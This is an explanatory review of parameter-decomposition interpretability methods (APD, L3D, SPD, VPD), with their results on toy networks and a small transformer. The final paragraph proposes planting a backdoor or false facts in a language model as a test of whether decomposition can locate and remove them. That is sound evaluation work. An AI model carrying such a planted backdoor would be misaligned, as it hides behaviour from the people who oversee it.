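The losses come from the idea of a shortest description. Naming one active component out of $C$ takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and describing what it does takes about $\alpha$ bits for each unit of rank. If two rank-one pieces are always active together, merging them saves $\log_2 C$ bits because we name one component instead of two. If they are often active separately, merging wastes $\alpha$ bits each time only one is needed. So $\alpha$ controls how finely the method divides the network. At zero everything merges, and at very large values every component has rank one.

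A set of components can meet these conditions without explaining how the original network works. We could take a hundred unrelated networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks, and add a last component equal to $\theta$ minus their sum. The components would add up to $\theta$, and each input would need only one of them. Braun and colleagues therefore also want it to be possible to ablate the inactive components by any amount and in any combination without changing the output. The last component fails this test, because adding some of it to one of the hundred networks would usually ruin the result. APD can't check every combination, so it uses the attributions as an approximation.

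### Results on toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct components they could work out beforehand. One network compresses five inputs into two hidden values and then reconstructs them, which is possible because few inputs are active at a time. Its weight matrix has five columns, one per input, and each column is a natural component. Singular value decomposition, the usual way to factorise a matrix, can't find these components because it returns at most two for a matrix with two rows.

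APD found them. The learned columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true columns, and 0.996 in a larger version with 40 inputs and 10 hidden values. But the learned columns were too short, at 89% and 94% of the true lengths.

A harder test used a network that computed 100 functions of the form $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ with only 50 neurons, so every neuron had to contribute to several functions. APD learned a component for each function, and these components used the same neurons as the original network. Braun and colleagues then ablated half of the components at random. The output hardly changed unless the ablated half included the components for the active inputs, in which case the error rose sharply. However, some components also partly computed a second function. When the 50 neurons were split across two layers, APD still found components that spanned both layers, but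 more of them combined two functions.

The results depended heavily on $k$. In the 100-function network, one input was active on average, so $k=1$ seems the natural choice. Fewer components carried out two complete functions at $k=1.28$ than at $k=1$, but APD divided some functions among several components. Nobody knows the right value for a real network. Braun and colleagues also tested APD on a network whose weights they wrote by hand. Minor changes to the settings caused large divergences there, and Braun and colleagues describe the result they show as cherry-picked.

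Memory is another obstacle, since each component can be as large as the original network. In the worst case, memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

A related method finds directions in parameter space without requiring them to add up to the weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients instead. For each input $x_i$, they pick another input at random and use its output $y_r$ as a reference. They then calculate

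$$\nabla_\theta D\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_r\big),$$

which shows how to change the parameters to move the output for $x_i$ towards or away from the reference. The method, called L3D, learns one linear map that turns this gradient into a short list of numbers, one per direction, and another that rebuilds the gradient from the largest few. Training minimises the difference between the original and rebuilt gradients. To save memory, L3D restricts the directions to low rank.

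L3D is closer than APD to the saliency profile of Levin and colleagues, but it measures the gradient along each learned direction instead of within each filter, and averages over many references. It doesn't need the correct label, because it compares two of the network's own outputs.

On the network with five inputs and two hidden values, L3D found five directions nearly parallel to the true ones. The reconstructed gradients were still off by 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues relate to interference when several inputs are active together. Moving the parameters along one direction mainly changed the output for the matching input, and moving them far enough switched that computation off completely. They warn that this is less straightforward in more complex networks. They also present preliminary results for a transformer and a convolutional network.

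L3D's directions describe sensitivity and needn't add up to the weights, so a direction isn't a part of the network that we could remove. We have to decide how far to move along it, and its sign is arbitrary. Removing one of APD's components is well defined, but APD chooses the components using a gradient that may poorly predict the effect of removing them.

### Learning which pieces an input needs

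In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) dropped gradient attributions for this reason. They note that these attributions often approximate a component's true importance poorly and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. In the redundant pair, $\min(1,a+b)$ with $a=b=1$, both parts have an attribution of zero, so attribution would give no reason to select either.

Their method, SPD, also uses smaller building blocks. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices,

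$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^T.$$

Each piece, called a subcomponent, reads the input along the vector $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix, each piece is described by 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A component that spans several layers consists of several pieces, which we have to group afterwards.

To replace the attributions, SPD learns a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. A value of 0 means that we should be able to ablate the piece by any amount, and a value of 1 means that we can't ablate it at all. The method multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1:

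$$m_c=g_c(x)+(1-g_c(x))\,r_c,\qquad r_c\ \text{uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

Then it checks whether the network still gives the original output. One step of training looks like this:

```
target = original network's output on x
for each piece c:
    g[c] = predicted importance of c on x
    r[c] = random number between 0 and 1
    m[c] = g[c] + (1 - g[c]) * r[c]
output = network's output on x, using the sum of
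         m[c] * U[c] * V[c]^T as each weight matrix
loss = distance(output, target)
       + penalty if the pieces don't add up to the weights
       + penalty on the size of every g[c]
update the pieces and the importance predictors
```

A small neural network predicts each piece's importance from $V_c\cdot z$, where $z$ is the activation entering the weight matrix. The penalty on importance pushes these predictions towards zero, while the distance between outputs raises them for pieces the network needs. SPD also compares outputs with only one layer masked at a time, to make training less noisy.

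Unlike COAR, which also relies on random ablations, SPD learns the sub-models themselves, and its predictors apply to any input.

If we multiply the two parts of the redundant pair by masks $m_a$ and $m_b$, the output stays at 1 as long as $m_a+m_b\ge1$. Each mask can fall as low as its part's causal importance, $g_a$ or $g_b$, so we need $g_a+g_b\ge1$. SPD penalises $g_a^p+g_b^p$, so the way it divides the importance depends on the setting $p$. If $p$ is below 1, the penalty is smallest when one part has an importance of 1 and the other 0, and if $p$ is above 1, it is smallest when each part has ½, the same as the Shapley value.

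A piece's causal importance also differs from its contribution, meaning its share of the output. Suppose the output is $a+b$ with $a=10$ and $b=1$. Any ablation of either part changes the output, so under a strict test both have an importance of 1, although $a$ contributes ten times as much. In practice, the penalty may lead the method to ignore small effects, but causal importance still measures whether an input needs a piece, not how much of the output the piece supplies.

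Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD recovered the known components in all the toy networks that Braun and colleagues used for APD, and that the recovered components were not too short. SPD also worked on two harder networks that APD could hardly handle. One added an identity matrix between the hidden values of the five-input network, and the other ran functions across more layers. Grouping the pieces was easy in these tests because the right groups were known.

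### Choosing the most damaging ablation

Random ablations can miss rare failures. Suppose a network breaks only when 20 particular pieces are all below half strength. If their masks are uniform between 0 and 1, this happens about once in a million samples, so training would almost never penalise the failure. The method could then wrongly rate all 20 pieces as unimportant.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, fix this with a method called adversarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD. It keeps SPD's random masks but adds masks chosen to do as much damage as possible:

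$$\max_{m_c\in[g_c(x),\,1]} D\big(f(x;W),\;f(x;W(m))\big).$$

Here $W(m)$ stands for the weights after masking. Training then changes the pieces and their importances to make this worst case less harmful. A piece with an importance of 1 can't be ablated at all, so the search can do damage only by ablating pieces with lower importance.

The search uses gradient ascent on the masks, which work like gates on the pieces. VPD uses the gradients only to choose which ablation to try. It then runs the ablated network and measures the damage directly.

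The strict test treats pieces that cancel as important. If two pieces add 5 and −5 to an output, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the output by 5. The test requires that removing any combination of unimportant pieces leave the output unchanged, so both pieces must count as important.

VPD differs from SPD in two other ways. It keeps whatever remains after subtracting all the pieces from a weight matrix as an extra component, so the components always sum exactly to the original matrix, and it treats this remainder as unimportant on every input. It also penalises pieces that are important too often. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed that a single piece sometimes had two unrelated functions, one when its incoming activation was strongly positive and the other when strongly negative. The extra penalty makes VPD more likely to split such a piece in two.

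### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large text dataset. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors and divided the other 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces. Only 9,972 of these pieces ever had much effect. On average, 205 of those, or about 2%, were important at each token.

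To check the decomposition, they measured how well the model still predicted text under various masks. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model needed to predict text equally well.

| Pieces in use | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
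| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Running only the pieces that VPD considers important gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. Removing the other pieces must therefore lose much of what the model learned later. The two models' losses still look close because late training lowers the loss only slowly.

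The decomposition does less well on the worst-case test, which searches for harmful masks. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. For comparison, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence below 11, measured in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is clearly not robust to searches of 160 steps or more, but argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

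The researchers compared VPD with transcoders, which learn a large set of simple units that imitate a layer's feed-forward block, with only a few units active at a time. Some transcoders imitated one layer and others wrote to several. When the researchers replaced all four feed-forward blocks, VPD raised the loss less than either type of transcoder for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. However, VPD had been trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's activations. VPD no longer had a clear lead when the methods had the same training objectives, although it generalized better than the transcoders to an objective it hadn't been trained on.

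Another comparison gives better evidence that the pieces VPD finds aren't artifacts of the method. Making a transcoder larger usually produces more and narrower units, a problem known as feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available to VPD from half to four times the original, and it always used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting those active at least once per million tokens. The number of units the transcoders used grew almost in proportion to their size.

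The pieces were also about as easy to interpret as the transcoder units. To test this, the researchers gave a language model several passages that activated the same piece and one that didn't, and asked it to identify the one that didn't. VPD's scores were competitive with those of layer-by-layer transcoders and higher than those of transcoders trained on the final output, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

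### Attention computations across several heads

The decomposition is direct evidence that attention heads can be the wrong units. In the model's second attention layer (layer 1 in Bushnaq and colleagues' numbering), one head gives most of its attention to the previous token. Researchers would normally call it a previous-token head and treat it as the sub-model responsible for this behavior. VPD instead found one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix that work together, both with substantial weights in several heads.

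We can separate such pairs because an attention score is a sum over them. Let $x_t$ be the activation at the current token and $x_s$ the activation at an earlier one. If we ignore the effect of distance between tokens, a head's score is

$$\sum_{c,c'}(V_{Q,c}\cdot x_t)\,(U_{Q,c}\cdot U_{K,c'})\,(V_{K,c'}\cdot x_s).$$

Each term is the joint contribution of one query piece and one key piece. The actual model also applies a rotation between the two $U$ vectors. This rotation depends on the distance between the tokens, so the term can be larger when they are close together.

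The query-key pair for previous tokens was strongest at short distances in several heads. Ablating its query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query piece had no visible effect. The same query piece also directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text when it combines with a different key piece, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. So computations and heads have a many-to-many relationship.

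Heads are sometimes a reasonable approximation. For example, a query piece that responds to verbs such as "is" after "it" or "there" has most of its weight in one head and a smaller share in another. But a ranking of heads would still combine that piece with whatever else those two heads do.

### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues fitted new importances for this one prediction. They found six pieces when they searched for the smallest set that works with everything else removed, and 150 when the set also had to work under random and adversarial masks on the other pieces.

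The six pieces form two pathways. One starts at "princess", where pieces in the first layer detect that the word is female. Attention in the last layer then carries this information to "lost". Ablating the piece that writes the information there changes the model's top answer to "his". The other starts at "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The six are also the most prominent pieces in the larger set.

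To draw the connections, the researchers multiply a gradient by the sending piece's activation and its importance:

$$\text{attribution}(c'\to c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*}a_{c'}\,g_{c'}.$$

Here $a_c$ is how strongly piece $c$ responds, and the star means that Bushnaq and colleagues block all routes through other pieces, so only direct effects count. They acknowledge that these connections, like gradients in general, hold only near one input and can mislead where attention is saturated.

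The following table shows the probability of "her" under three treatments of the pieces outside each set.

| Treatment of the other pieces | Set of 6 | Set of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Ablated by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Ablated adversarially | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces alone do better than the full model, which is a warning sign. The full model gives "her" a probability of only 0.586 because other pieces support other answers, and the small set leaves out both those pieces and the ones that suppress them. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six pieces are enough to produce the answer but don't come close to fully explaining how the model produces it. They believe the same problem affects a large fraction of published work on subnetworks, because researchers usually select a subnetwork by removing the rest and checking that the behaviour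 remains.

One objection is that adversarial masks create networks that never occur in practice. With thousands of pieces to adjust, a search can probably find some combination that breaks almost any prediction. The size of the set also depends on the search. Random masks alone gave a set of 14 pieces, four steps of adversarial search gave 150, and a longer search would presumably give more. Comparing the set of 6 with the set of 150 also isn't quite fair, because the penalty on importance was about eleven times stronger in the search for the smaller set.

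An example about closing brackets answers part of this objection. After an opening angle bracket, the letter "u", a comma and the letter "v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. The penalties differed by only a factor of two in this example, yet the sets contained 14 and 158 pieces. More importantly, when Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the output pieces of attention layer 1 at "v" in the original model, with no adversarial search, the probability fell to 0.015. When they removed everything outside the larger set and ablated the same output pieces, the probability stayed at about 1. A test that only removes the rest of the network would therefore make this layer look unimportant, even though the full model can't make the prediction without it.

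This is good evidence that sufficiency tests can mislead, but it doesn't show how many published subnetworks are wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't re-examine the published studies, many of which claim only that a subnetwork is sufficient. The six pieces meet that narrower standard rather well, and they also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece has a single function, editing the piece should change that function. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a piece in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley face, but not to ordinary colons. They kept the reading vector $V_c$ and replaced the writing vector $U_c$ with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

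They compared this edit with applying LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix, to the same matrix. LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and in other text. With only 10 examples, it had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers call their investigation very preliminary, and the edit was the first interpretable one they tried.

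The manual edit is therefore not a better way to change a model when examples are available. But it needed no training, and it had the effect the piece's description suggested. The LoRA comparison also depended on the decomposition, because the researchers used the piece's importance to find the emoticons for the training examples.

### Scale, cost and whether there are mechanisms to find

The language model that VPD decomposed is tiny by current standards, about a ninetieth the size of GPT-J, which Hase and colleagues edited. The smallest and clearest mechanisms may be easier to find in a small model, and we don't know whether the same settings would work on a large one.

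VPD's resource demands are a milder problem than APD's. A rank-one piece of this model takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to store, so all 38,912 pieces take between 60 and 149 million, compared with 28 million for the matrices themselves. The same number of full-sized components would take over a trillion. But VPD also has to train the importance predictors and search for harmful masks at every step, and the analysis afterwards takes human effort. Each of the prompts studied still involved about 150 pieces. Braun and colleagues argue that the main alternative, learning a dictionary of activations for every layer and then the connections between them, might require even more resources, but the two approaches' requirements haven't been measured for a large model.

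A deeper objection is that a network may have no unique set of mechanisms. The methods assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input and that the mechanisms add together in parameter space. Braun and colleagues call this the assumption of parameter linearity and say that whether it holds for real networks is an empirical question. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly say that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

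The stable number of pieces supports the assumption, because a method that merely fitted the data could have used the extra capacity. The failure under longer adversarial searches and the loss of performance when only the important pieces remain count against it, or at least against this particular decomposition. A network could also be partly decomposable, with clear mechanisms for brackets and pronouns alongside a large remainder that doesn't divide neatly.

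Planting a known mechanism in a language model would allow a stronger test than either toy networks or an ordinary language model. Researchers could train the model with a backdoor or a set of false facts, decompose it without using what they know about the planted mechanism, and check whether removing a few pieces removes only what they planted. It would help for another group to run the test, since Bushnaq and Sharkey co-wrote all four papers on these methods.
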